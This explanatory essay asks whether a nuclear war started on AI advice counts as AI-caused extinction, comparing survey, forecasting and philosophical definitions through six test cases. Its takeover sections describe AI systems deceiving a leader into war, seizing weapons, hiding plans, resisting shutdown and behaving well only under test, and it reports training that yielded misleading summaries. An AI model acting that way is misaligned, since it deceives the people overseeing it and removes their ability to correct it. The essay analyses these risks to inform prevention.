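# Would a nuclear war started on AI advice count as AI causing human extinction? What definitions of AI catastrophe cover

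## The question, the terms and six test cases

"AI catastrophe" means very large-scale harm that comes about through artificial intelligence. The worst form is human extinction, the death of every human being. Discussions mostly focus on two scenarios, in which people use AI as a weapon or an AI system escapes human control. A nuclear war that a government starts on an AI system's advice doesn't fit clearly into either, and definitions in surveys, forecasts, laws and research papers differ on whether it counts.

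Suppose two nuclear-armed states are three days into a standoff over a naval blockade. One government has an AI system that analyzes satellite images, intercepted calls and troop movements to estimate what the other side will do next. On the third night, the system estimates an 80% chance of an enemy strike within twelve hours and ranks a first strike as the option that loses the fewest of the country's own people. The president, who had meant to wait, orders the attack. The other side fires back, and over the next few years cold and hunger kill everyone who survived the bombs. The president gave the order and the system disobeyed no one, but she would not have ordered the attack without it.

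Whether a nuclear war started on AI advice counts as AI causing extinction affects what people mean by "p(doom)", a figure often stated in the AI industry. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer of September 2026, defines it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Elon Musk has put his at around 20%, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Axios notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The word "causes" is just as ambiguous. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which suggests he counts nuclear war separately. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025),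 in *Against racing to AGI*, by contrast, treat nuclear instability as a catastrophic AI risk that gets too little attention. If a forecaster gives 4% to extinction through an AI takeover and 2% to extinction in a nuclear war that AI advice sets off, his chance of "extinction from AI" is either 4% or 6%, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell whether it includes the war.

The precautions differ too. To stop an AI system that escapes control, researchers work on kill switches and other safeguards. None of these would have helped the president in the blockade, because her system had not escaped. She needed more time, a second source, or advisers who knew when to doubt the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that military escalation can grow out of automated systems, human choices, incomplete information and pressure to respond, even if no AI decides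 on war. The safeguards therefore have to protect the chance to verify and deliberate before anyone does something irreversible.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe

Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". Ord (2020), *The precipice*, similarly defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This covers human extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation, and a civilisation that survives but is stuck in a terrible form. An existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe, but Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that writers often blur the two terms.

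Global catastrophe is a broader category still. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković use "global catastrophic risk" loosely to mean a risk that might seriously damage human well-being across the world. Forecasters who need a more precise threshold often set it at the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

A nuclear war can fall under any of these terms, depending on how it ends. If it kills a fifth of humanity and the rest rebuild, it is a global catastrophe. If the survivors are reduced to subsistence and advanced civilisation never returns, it is an existential catastrophe but not extinction. If nobody survives, all the terms apply.

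There is no settled definition of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) considers definitions based on extinction, the actual loss of value, the loss of expected value, and the loss of potential. She finds extinction alone a poor definition. Humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, so the catastrophe has to be *early* extinction, and even that leaves out a permanent worldwide dictatorship. She also thinks the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by other beings need not be a disaster, provided that they have the intelligence and capacity for well-being that made humans matter. If AI killed every human and a civilisation of machines carried on, humans would be extinct in the plain sense, but intelligent life from Earth would still exist, and we would have to know how good the machines' future was before calling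 the event an existential catastrophe.

Greaves herself prefers a definition by expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability on the evidence. Write E for the expected value of humanity's future as things stand, E(C) for its expected value on the supposition that some event C happens, and E(X) for its expected value if humanity died out at once and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

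E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

where α is a large fraction. She suggests 90% but thinks 50% reasonable too. The supposition is a causal one: it covers what C would bring about and leaves the past alone, so that the mere discovery of a disaster does not count as a second disaster. She would also require the loss to be permanent, to rule out a horror that is immense but brief.

The blockade shows how this works. Give the future a value of 1 if there is no war and 0 if there is, and say that the chance of war stands at 5% beforehand and at 60% on the supposition that the machine recommends a first strike. E is then 0.95, E(C) is 0.40 and E(X) is 0. The recommendation has cost humanity 0.55 of the 0.95 that it had to lose, or 58%. With α at 50% the recommendation is already an existential catastrophe, before anyone has acted on it. With α at 90% it is not, and the title passes to the order to launch.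 (If the president then refused, her refusal would qualify for the opposite term that Greaves discusses, "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as a catastrophe is bad.)

The formula applies in the same way whether C is an asteroid, a virus or a line of text on a screen. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions also specify what humanity loses but not how. That is sensible if the aim is to say how bad an event would be, but it leaves "AI catastrophe" only partly defined.

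Researchers who sort extinction risks by origin do not always have a separate category for AI. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) classify each risk by how it starts, how it grows to a global scale and how it reaches everyone. They classify the start by how many people set off the harm and what those people knew and intended. A nuclear war that begins with a system fault or a human error is an "accident risk". A war in which large numbers of people set out to do harm is a "conflict risk", even though it may kill the same number of people. Advanced AI appears in this part of the scheme only as a possible example of an "unseen risk", where a small group sets off a harm that it did not know was possible. A nuclear war that began because an AI system misread a radar signal would presumably be an accident risk, as it would be if a faulty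 chip had caused the error.

So "AI catastrophe" needs a second definition that specifies how the AI must be linked to the outcome. Greaves allows that the concept itself could include a condition on the source, such as badly managed new technology, but this would make the term less simple and less widely useful. She also gives an example that shows why the link must be stated carefully. Suppose somebody helps a stranger across the road, and by a long chain of accidents this leads to a permanent tyranny a century later. Calling the help a catastrophe seems at least a little strange. One remedy she considers is to require that the causal chain be predictable, or that it hold up under small changes in the starting conditions. Anyone who blames an AI system for a war has to make a similar choice. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, make one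 in passing when they set out to study cases where the use or misuse of AI plays a "sine qua non role", meaning that it is a but-for cause, without which the extinction would not have happened.

### How a nuclear order comes about

The American procedure is the best documented. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power that the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces to a 1948 policy. A network of satellites, radars, command posts and radio links supports the president. According to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), this network must satisfy an "always/never" rule, under which the forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order and no weapon may ever go off without one.

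When leaders believe the country is under attack, the warning, assessment, options, decision and transmission stages must all fit within a missile's flight time. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* puts that time at 30 minutes, or 15 for missiles from submarines close to the coast.

Satellites give the first warning by detecting the heat of a launch within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars then find the missiles in mid-flight, ten to fifteen minutes after launch, according to a timeline from the disarmament group Global Zero (2020). Assessment means deciding whether the signals amount to an attack. As a safeguard at this stage, the warning system draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

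The president then joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and military advisers, who describe the possible attack, and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options for responding (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Staff prepare many of these options long in advance. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2024) also mentions rapid planning for unforeseen contingencies. The president would have at most ten minutes to decide, according to an estimate by the former launch officer Bruce Blair (The Japan Times, 2017).

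According to Brookings (2020), to transmit the order, the president proves his or her identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit", an official confirms that the order is genuine, and Strategic Command passes it to the launch crews, who run their own checks. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reports Blair's estimate that land-based missiles would then fire within two minutes and submarines within fifteen, and that nobody could reverse the order.

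A first strike skips the warning stage, and no incoming missile sets the clock. In the blockade the clock was a forecast.

Decision support, meaning AI that sorts information, forecasts or recommends while a person decides, could be used at every stage before transmission. It could classify sensor data, summarize intelligence for the conference, draft and compare strike options, or recommend one. Some of these uses are close to current practice. According to Global Zero's timeline, computers already update the predicted impact areas as radar data come in. The Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) places AI mainly in "make sense", where it is meant to process incoming information and speed up the commander's decisions,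 and notes that the Pentagon plans to bring nuclear command into the network under the same strategy.

Official American policy limits AI's role in nuclear decisions but may not rule out a launch based on bad AI advice. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2022 commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decision, and a later statement by Congress that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. The general then leading Strategic Command said that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". A machine that launched weapons on its own would break these commitments, but one that gave bad advice to an officer who read it and passed it on in good faith might not. Cortino and Murphy expect the functions of nuclear command to blur together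 in a crisis, as people rush to reconcile conflicting inputs, so a mistake in the assessment could easily reach the president as an option.

### Six test cases

In each of the following cases, everyone dies by stipulation, so the cases differ only in what the AI did and what people did with it. Vold and Harris report that experts think a real nuclear war would be relatively unlikely to kill everyone.

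In case 1, background use, an AI system summarises reports for a leader who would have attacked anyway. Without the system, a clerk would have written the summaries and the leader would have launched the missiles on the same day.

In case 2, the false alarm, an AI system misreads sensor data as an attack, and the leader retaliates against a strike that never took place. In the United States, the error would have to get past a check by two independent sources, which is easier to imagine if the same software interprets both.

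In case 3 (followed recommendation), an AI system without goals of its own recommends a first strike, and the leader orders it but would not otherwise have done so. The blockade scenario is this case. The system may have a flaw, or it may have answered a badly framed question quite well.

Case 4 is deliberate deception. An AI system has a goal of its own that a war would serve, and it falsifies its advice to bring the war about. The leader might read the same words as in case 3.

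In case 5, delegated launch, a state authorises an AI system to launch nuclear weapons without a further human order, and the system launches in error. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It also concedes that delegation to AI could make such decisions more rational.

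Case 6, seizure of weapons. An AI system takes control of nuclear weapons against the state's will and fires them.

A human orders the attack in cases 1 to 4. In case 5 people gave their permission earlier, perhaps years earlier, and in case 6 they never gave it. Case 4 by definition involves an AI with a purpose of its own. That is also the natural reading of case 6, though a system could in principle seize weapons through a malfunction. The six cases leave out effects that AI might have without playing any part in a nuclear decision. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI could make it much easier to locate an opponent's submarines and missiles, which would make a preventive strike more feasible and every nuclear power more nervous.

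There are four main views of such cases. On the but-for view, the war is an AI catastrophe if it would not have happened without the AI, whoever gave the order. On the control view, it is an AI catastrophe only if the AI escaped human control, so a war started by a leader who took bad advice is a different kind of disaster. On the risk-factor view, nuclear war caused the extinction, and AI was one of the things that made the war more likely. On the misplaced-trust view, the danger came from people trusting the AI more than its reliability warranted, and those people are responsible for what followed.

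## The view that it counts if it would not have happened without AI

The but-for view counts the blockade war as an AI catastrophe, since the president would have waited without the system's advice.

The best reason for this broad view is that people mostly define AI catastrophes in order to prevent them. If an airliner hits a hillside because the pilot misread a badly designed altimeter, investigators will record the pilot's mistake but also recommend a new altimeter, and the manufacturer can't dismiss the crash just because a person was flying. A defence ministry deciding whether to install an AI system in a command post is in the manufacturer's position. It has little influence over how frightened a president will be in a crisis, but it decides what appears on her screen and whether anyone checks it. If the ministry's list of AI catastrophes left out every war that a person ordered, it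 could shorten the list simply by requiring a person to give the final order.

The but-for view also doesn't require planners to find out whether the system had a goal, or what it was, which they may be unable to do. The leader in case 4, whom the system deceives, may read the same words as the leader in case 3. The ministry can prevent both wars by not letting leaders consult the system.

Researchers have written versions of this view into at least two definitions that others then used to estimate AI risk, one for a 2020 survey and one for a 2022 forecasting tournament. The blockade war counts under both definitions, but they differ greatly in what else they cover.

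### War as an AI risk in a 2020 survey

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They wanted to know what form an AI catastrophe would take, rather than how likely one was, so they told respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred. They then asked for the probability of each of five scenarios and of "other scenarios".

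One definition of an AI catastrophe is a catastrophe that humanity could have avoided "had humanity's development, deployment or governance of AI been otherwise". This covers catastrophes that AI causes directly, and those in which AI is only a risk factor, provided that no catastrophe would have occurred without AI's involvement. It also covers a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

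Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals other than the ones people want. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In another, developers accidentally train several systems to seek influence, and the systems fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. Another scenario, "misuse", covers only intentional misuse of AI and excludes misuse in wars that AI made possible.

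Those wars belong to the remaining scenario, "war", in which a conflict between humans, made worse by developments in AI, ends in existential catastrophe. The catastrophe would not have happened without those developments, but its proximate cause is "the deliberate actions of humans", such as the use of nuclear weapons. Case 3 is very close to this, because the president deliberately gives the order and would not have given it without the machine's recommendation. But the scenario is broader than case 3, because "developments in AI" covers more than advice. It would also include a war that broke out because AI had made submarines easy to find, even if no leader had consulted a machine.

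The medians for the five named scenarios all lay between 10% and 12.5%, so the typical respondent thought war about as likely a form of AI catastrophe as a hostile superintelligence. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%. The median respondent's total for the three misaligned-AI scenarios was 50%, more than the sum of the three separate medians, which is possible because medians, unlike averages, need not add up. Respondents gave all these percentages on the assumption that an AI existential catastrophe occurs. Someone who gave "war" 10% and put the overall chance of such a catastrophe at 20% would therefore have put the chance of an AI-driven war of this kind at 2%.

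Respondents disagreed widely. At least one person gave each scenario a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die). Since their first year in the field, 69% had lowered their probability for the hostile superintelligence scenario, possibly because they had come to think other scenarios were more likely.

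Respondents gave these figures more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and nearly all the respondents came from one small professional community. The figures are poor evidence of how likely an AI-driven war is today, but they show that people who worked on AI risk were willing to count a war that humans ordered.

Later work kept that boundary. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* bases its catalogue of disasters on the survey and keeps the survey's war category, which includes "nuclear war provoked by AI monitoring". Martin uses "misuse" for any catastrophe that arises mainly from human decisions about AI, whether or not anyone meant harm, and excludes those in which AI clearly works against its operators' decisions. Under this scheme, a war started by a false alarm or by following an AI's recommendation is an existential risk from AI, while deliberate deception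 and the seizure of weapons by AI belong to a separate study of AI takeover. Martin ranks war as the biggest threat in the catalogue, but the ranking deserves little weight because it comes from scores that Martin describes as initial intuition. The classification doesn't depend on those scores.

### The tournament's rule

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with a good record on shorter-range questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups argued for four months without much changing each other's views. A forecasting question needs a resolution rule, set in advance, for what counts as a yes, so the organisers had to decide when an extinction would be "due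 to AI".

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the same institute, restates and adopts the rule. Extinction means that the world's population falls below 5,000, and AI must be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. The organisers defined "direct or proximate cause" broadly, although "proximate" ordinarily means close. It covers any event that would not have occurred, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the year before.

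The war in the blockade case counts under both definitions, though they use "proximate cause" in different senses. In the survey, it counts even though the proximate cause is the human order. Under the tournament's definition, AI itself has to be a proximate cause, but the phrase there means roughly a recent but-for cause, and the AI's recommendation was one.

The tournament's question about nuclear weapons used the same rule. According to its explanation, weapons were not a proximate cause of an event if they "could have failed unexpectedly without dramatically reducing the probability of the event". If the president's screen had gone blank on the third night of the blockade, she would have had no warning of a coming strike and would have waited, as she had meant to. The probability of war would have fallen dramatically, so the AI was a proximate cause.

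Imagining a blank screen in place of the AI can make the test too broad. If AI also ran the radio network that carries orders to the missile crews, no launch order would get through without it, so every nuclear war would count as an AI catastrophe. It would also count as an electricity catastrophe, by the same reasoning. The word "substantial" can exclude such cases only if somebody defines it. A better method is to imagine that people replace the AI with whatever did the job before. In case 1 that is the clerk, and the war happens anyway.

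The one-year limit deals with a different weakness, which is that a but-for test has no natural stopping point. The war would not have happened without the president's grandparents either, and Greaves's example of the stranger whom somebody helps across the road raised the same problem. The limit excludes the distant past, but crudely. If the president picks a reckless strike option drafted by an AI system, the war meets the limit if the system drafted it during the blockade, but not if it did so two years earlier and nobody has used AI since.

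It is also unclear when the year ends. In the blockade, the last survivors die several years after the launch. If "the event" is the moment the population drops below 5,000, the machine's advice came too early to count. The organisers can hardly have meant that, because their nuclear question covers deaths in a nuclear winter (the cold and darkness that may follow a nuclear war) for up to five years. Presumably the year runs back from the launch.

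The organisers provided a panel of experts to settle disputes over the nuclear question. There would be no panel after an extinction, so they rewarded answers to the long-range questions partly by how well forecasters predicted one another. The AI rule could therefore affect the results only through how forecasters understood it, and some may have had a narrower rule in mind. One team's written reasons for a low estimate included the claim that "a human will always be kept in the loop". Members of another team expected that nobody would give AI sole discretion over nuclear weapons. Both are reasons to doubt that cases 5 and 6 would happen, but a human is in the loop in cases 2, 3 and 4, and those wars count under the rule. These forecasters may also have thought that bad advice was too unlikely to mention. Other forecasters did consider such wars. Some worried that armed forces would use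 AI in responding to a suspected attack because the armed forces wrongly believed AI was less likely than people to launch by mistake.

One expert whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry. The interviewers asked for early signs that would change a person's estimate of extinction from AI, and this expert named countries bringing AI into nuclear launch decisions. The institute turned the idea into a question for 2030, which would resolve as yes if, for example, an official of a nuclear power announced such a step, or an official blamed an AI system for a launch or a malfunction. This sign fits the but-for view well but doesn't prove that the expert held it, because the interviewers accepted signs that were merely correlated with the outcome.

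### The six cases

The table applies the tournament's rule to the six test cases, replacing the AI with an ordinary substitute, and shows the survey's definition alongside.

| Case | What happens with a substitute for the AI | Tournament's rule | Survey's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Background use | The leader attacks on the same day | Does not count | Counts if some other choice about AI would have stopped the leader |
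| 2. False alarm | No alarm, so no retaliation | Counts | Counts |
| 3. Followed recommendation | The leader does not attack | Counts | Counts, as "war" |
| 4. Deliberate deception | No false advice, so no war | Counts | Counts |
| 5. Delegated launch | Nobody launches | Counts | Counts |
| 6. Seizure of weapons | The weapons stay under the state's control | Counts | Counts |

On this view, the wars in cases 2 and 5 count only if the AI made an error that its likely substitute would have avoided. If an older, simpler program would have mistaken the same radar echo for a missile, the false alarm would have happened anyway, and the war would not count. A war started by a delegated launch would not count either if the state would otherwise have relied on a cruder automatic trigger with the same fault.

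The rule treats case 3, the followed recommendation, the same as case 6, the seizure of weapons. Both belong on a list of the ways installing AI could end in extinction, but the rule doesn't show what kind of safeguard would have helped.

The difference between case 1 and case 3, by contrast, settles the verdict, and it may be invisible. Take two presidents who read the same recommendation at the same hour and give the same order. One had made up her mind at dinner, and the other had meant to wait. Only the second has started an AI catastrophe. An observer would see no difference, and the president herself might not know what she would have done with a blank screen. (The test has another known fault, in cases where two causes would each have been enough alone.)

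### Working with probabilities

When nobody can know what a leader would have done otherwise, an analyst can still compare how often such leaders launch with and without the AI. Suppose that in a certain kind of crisis a launch has a 2% chance without the system and a 20% chance with it. In 1,000 such crises there would be 20 launches without it and 200 with it. If the AI never prevents a launch, those 20 would have happened in any case, and the AI accounts for the other 180, which is 90% of the total. Write p for the chance of a launch with the AI and q for the chance without it. The share that would not have happened without the AI is then

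(p − q) / p

If the chance rises only from 10% to 20%, the share is half. In the blockade, where the recommendation raised the chance of war from 5% to 60%, the share is about 92%.

The formula gives the lowest possible figure for the AI's share because it assumes the AI never prevents a launch. A real system would probably calm a leader down sometimes, which would make the true share higher. When the chance of a launch rises from 10% to 20%, 1,000 crises bring 100 launches without the AI and 200 with it. If the AI prevents 60 of the original 100, then 40 of the 200 launches would have happened anyway and 160 would not, so the AI's share is 80%.

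Using such a share to decide whether a single war counts requires a threshold. The tournament's rule is that the event must have been "extremely unlikely" without AI. A war in a crisis with a 2% chance of war without AI would probably count, since 2% is arguably extremely unlikely, but a war in a crisis where that chance was 10% would not. Yet half or more of the wars in the 10% crises would not have happened without the AI, and a forecaster who follows the rule closely will leave all of them out.

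The same arithmetic shows a gap in the argument from prevention. Suppose a better system lowers the chance of a launch from 20% to 10%. In 1,000 crises, it prevents 150 of the 200 wars that would have happened without it and starts 50 new ones. Half of the resulting 100 wars are AI catastrophes on the but-for view. A ministry that counted only these catastrophes would switch the system off, even though that would double the number of wars. To decide whether to keep the system, the ministry also needs to estimate how many wars the system prevented, and prevented wars leave much less evidence.

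### A war that an unbuilt AI would have prevented

The most serious objection to the broad definition is that it covers too much, and one reader of the survey gave an example. Suppose that nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) by 2050, and that a nuclear war that year ends in existential catastrophe. Suppose also that a well-behaved AI of this kind would have prevented the war. The catastrophe would then not have happened if humanity had developed AI differently. Under the survey's definition, that makes it an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though no AI was involved.

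The survey team accepted this, replying that they had intended to include such cases and should have made that clear in the instructions. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to include them. One member of the team guessed that most participants had not thought of the point and that it had probably not distorted the results much, but conceded that this was hard to tell.

The tournament's rule doesn't lead to this result, because applying it means removing only the AI that was involved and considering whether the war would still happen. In the 2050 example there is no AI to remove. The survey's definition covers a disaster if any choice humanity could have made about AI would have led to survival, so the more good AI could do, the more disasters it covers. If a sufficiently advanced AI could have worked out how to deflect a large asteroid, then an asteroid that hits the Earth in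 2090 is an AI catastrophe too. Case 1 also counts under this definition if a better system could have talked the leader out of the attack. One of the authors did name a limit, but it excludes very little, only what humanity's decisions could not have changed, such as the laws of physics.

A second critic complained that the definition mixes the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little, so a figure based on it could support either shutting down AI research or funding more of it. The reply was that different decisions about AI would have averted the catastrophe in both situations, and that the survey was about threat models (accounts of how the harm would come about), not remedies.

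The reply is reasonable as a defence of the survey, but it gives much less support to the but-for view, whose best argument was that a broad definition guides prevention. In the blockade, the ministry should have kept the system away from the president, or at least had someone check it, whereas in the 2050 example people should have built a system that they did not have. The ministry could not learn which to do from a single heading that covers both. Putting both under one heading also stretches the meaning of "cause". If a house burns down in a town that never built a fire station, the missing station may be a scandal, but hardly anyone would say that fire stations caused the fire.

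A defender could rightly answer that the deaths a good AI would have prevented are as real as any others, and that people who want to slow AI development ought to take them into account. But those deaths should be counted as a harm of going without AI. Adding them to the catastrophes that AI brings about makes it harder to tell how large either harm is.

The but-for view is more defensible in a narrower form, which requires that an actual AI system played a recent and substantial part, and that an ordinary substitute would not have led to the same result. The survey's definition suggests this form in its clause about catastrophes that would not have occurred without AI's involvement. The narrower view covers the blockade war but not the 2050 war. AI need not be the only cause, or even the main one. The blockade war also would not have happened without the president's order, the missiles or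 the naval blockade, so it is a nuclear catastrophe too, and a forecaster who adds the AI and nuclear totals may count it twice.

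## The view that it counts only if AI escapes human control

On the control view, the blockade war counts only as a nuclear catastrophe, because an "AI catastrophe" requires AI systems to act outside human control. The president's system never did. She could have ignored it or had it switched off, and it would not have resisted.

The best argument for this narrow definition is that it picks out what is new about AI. Leaders acted on bad intelligence long before computers, and governments know roughly what helps, such as a second source or a slower procedure. But no earlier machine had aims of its own and worked to stop people from correcting it. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws a contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable AI system with the wrong objectives would try to spread,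 and it might be cleverer than the people who wanted to contain it. Vold and Harris similarly give most of their attention to the control problem because it is specific to AI, whereas AI arms races and AI weapons have much in common with dangers already known from nuclear weapons.

A definition that includes every war fought with AI hides this difference. A forecaster might put the total risk at 6%, with 4% from an AI takeover and 2% from a war like the blockade. A government that saw only the total couldn't tell that a third of the risk would remain even if engineers found a way to keep every AI system under control.

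### From capability to extinction

The threat model behind the control view starts with AI becoming much more capable. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could do the same, and so on. Bostrom later suggested that this cycle might begin with a more modest program that could improve its own architecture. The result could be a superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in virtually every field. Vold and Harris give reasons why the cycle might stall. For example, each gain in intelligence might be harder to achieve than the last.

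Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that a system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals, so a brilliant system need not have goals that people would call wise. Its goals would come from its training, which can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, describes a program that researchers rewarded for picking up a coin in a video game. At first the coin always appeared in the same place, and the program learned to go there. When the coin appeared somewhere else, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, people rated a system's summaries of texts without enough time to check them properly, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations.

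The danger of a strange goal comes from what a system might do to achieve it. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that some things are useful for almost any goal, so many different systems are likely to pursue them. A system whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to make itself hard to switch off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Money, computing power and influence over people would help with most goals too. A system that followed this reasoning would hide its plans from anyone who might interfere with them.

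If the system became capable enough, it could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technology and other strengths to dominate the world completely. It might then kill everyone deliberately, to remove the only beings who could stop it. Extinction could also be a side effect, much as people have threatened other species by taking over their environment without wishing to harm them.

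Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website, that even a 5% chance of killing every human would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI.

The argument that Vold and Harris reconstruct from Bostrom and others is more cautious. It concludes only that people *could* build an AI system that threatens humanity's existence, and leaves open how likely this is. Carlsmith tries to estimate the likelihood. He breaks the argument into six premises about the world by 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

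1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
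4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%, an estimate he called highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He gave the first premise about 65%, so the 5% estimate implies a roughly 8% chance that the other five are all true once such systems are feasible.

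His version needs fewer assumptions than Good's or Bostrom's. It requires neither explosive growth in intelligence nor a single machine that rules the world. Many AI systems could compete with one another and still leave people with no say, just as chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the planet. Superintelligence may not be necessary either. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a future in which millions of AI systems with merely human abilities run much of the economy and many of the weapons, and suggest that a struggle between them and humans could end in destruction.

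Critics have focused on instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent may find something useful for its goals without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So it isn't enough to show that power would be useful to most AI systems, or that they would seek some of it. The argument works only if the systems care so little about people that they would accept the permanent ruin of humanity to gain power. Some unintended goals, such as slightly overvaluing green tea, are harmless.

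Thorstad also doubts that training will produce such extreme goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which he says was far from the best model available, and it refused on moral grounds. That is good evidence that the model could predict what people would think of the plan, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do. As Carlsmith notes, a system whose goals depended on being deployed would have every reason to behave well in tests. Thorstad's logical point is stronger, and the threat model's defenders still have to show why goals would go wrong by so much. His criticism is about how often AI will escape control, so someone could accept all of it and still hold that only an escape should be called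 an "AI catastrophe".

### Why the machine need not feel anything

None of the steps above involves sentience, the capacity to feel. A chess program will trap its opponent's queen without enjoying it, and a player doesn't need to know whether it feels anything to predict its next move. Popular accounts, however, often describe the danger as a machine that becomes "sentient" and turns against its makers. Vold and Harris think that films have misled people about this by dwelling on conscious AI systems that decide to destroy humanity.

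Carlsmith similarly counts a system as a planner if it does something close enough to using a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives, where "close enough" means that the same predictions hold. The *International AI Safety Report* uses words such as "scheming" for what systems do, and explains that they imply neither sentience nor human-like thought. Assuming that a system must be sentient to scheme can lead to false comfort. A defence ministry that learned for certain that its system felt nothing would be no closer to knowing whether the system was lying. Sentience would matter for a different reason, because people might owe a sentient system some moral concern, as Carlsmith notes.

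### The six cases

The control view excludes the first three cases. In case 1, the AI only summarises reports, and the leader would have attacked anyway. In case 2, the AI misreads a sensor. Both systems do what people asked of them, though the second does it badly, and neither resists correction.

In case 3, the president followed the AI's recommendation and acted differently because of it. Carlsmith distinguishes a system that pursues the wrong objective from one that pursues the right objective badly. An AI built to make money on the stock market makes a mistake when it picks a stock that falls, but it still has the goal its builders wanted. An AI system that overestimates the chance of an enemy strike has made the same kind of mistake. Carlsmith also excludes systems that produce plans without using them to advance objectives of their own, which fairly describes software that ranks military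 options on request.

The case is less clear if the ministry trained the blockade system to minimise its own country's deaths and forgot to include deaths in other countries. The objective would then be wrong, and a first strike might follow logically from it. But the system would still not have hidden anything or resisted being switched off, so the war still wouldn't count on the control view.

Case 4, deliberate deception, does count. The president gives the order, as in case 3, but the AI system has deceived her into giving it. Carlsmith lists persuasion, deception, and sowing conflict and mistrust among people as ways a system could gain power. He also allows that a system able only to answer questions can be an agent with plans. So a human order doesn't show that humans were in control, just as a bank manager tricked into opening the vault isn't in control of the bank's money.

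Some definitions of loss of control still fit case 4 badly. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Suppose a technician discovers the deception an hour after the launch and unplugs the machine. People have easily regained control of the AI, so the definition isn't met, even though the missiles are still in the air. A supporter of the control view should therefore consider whether people could correct the system in time to prevent the harm.

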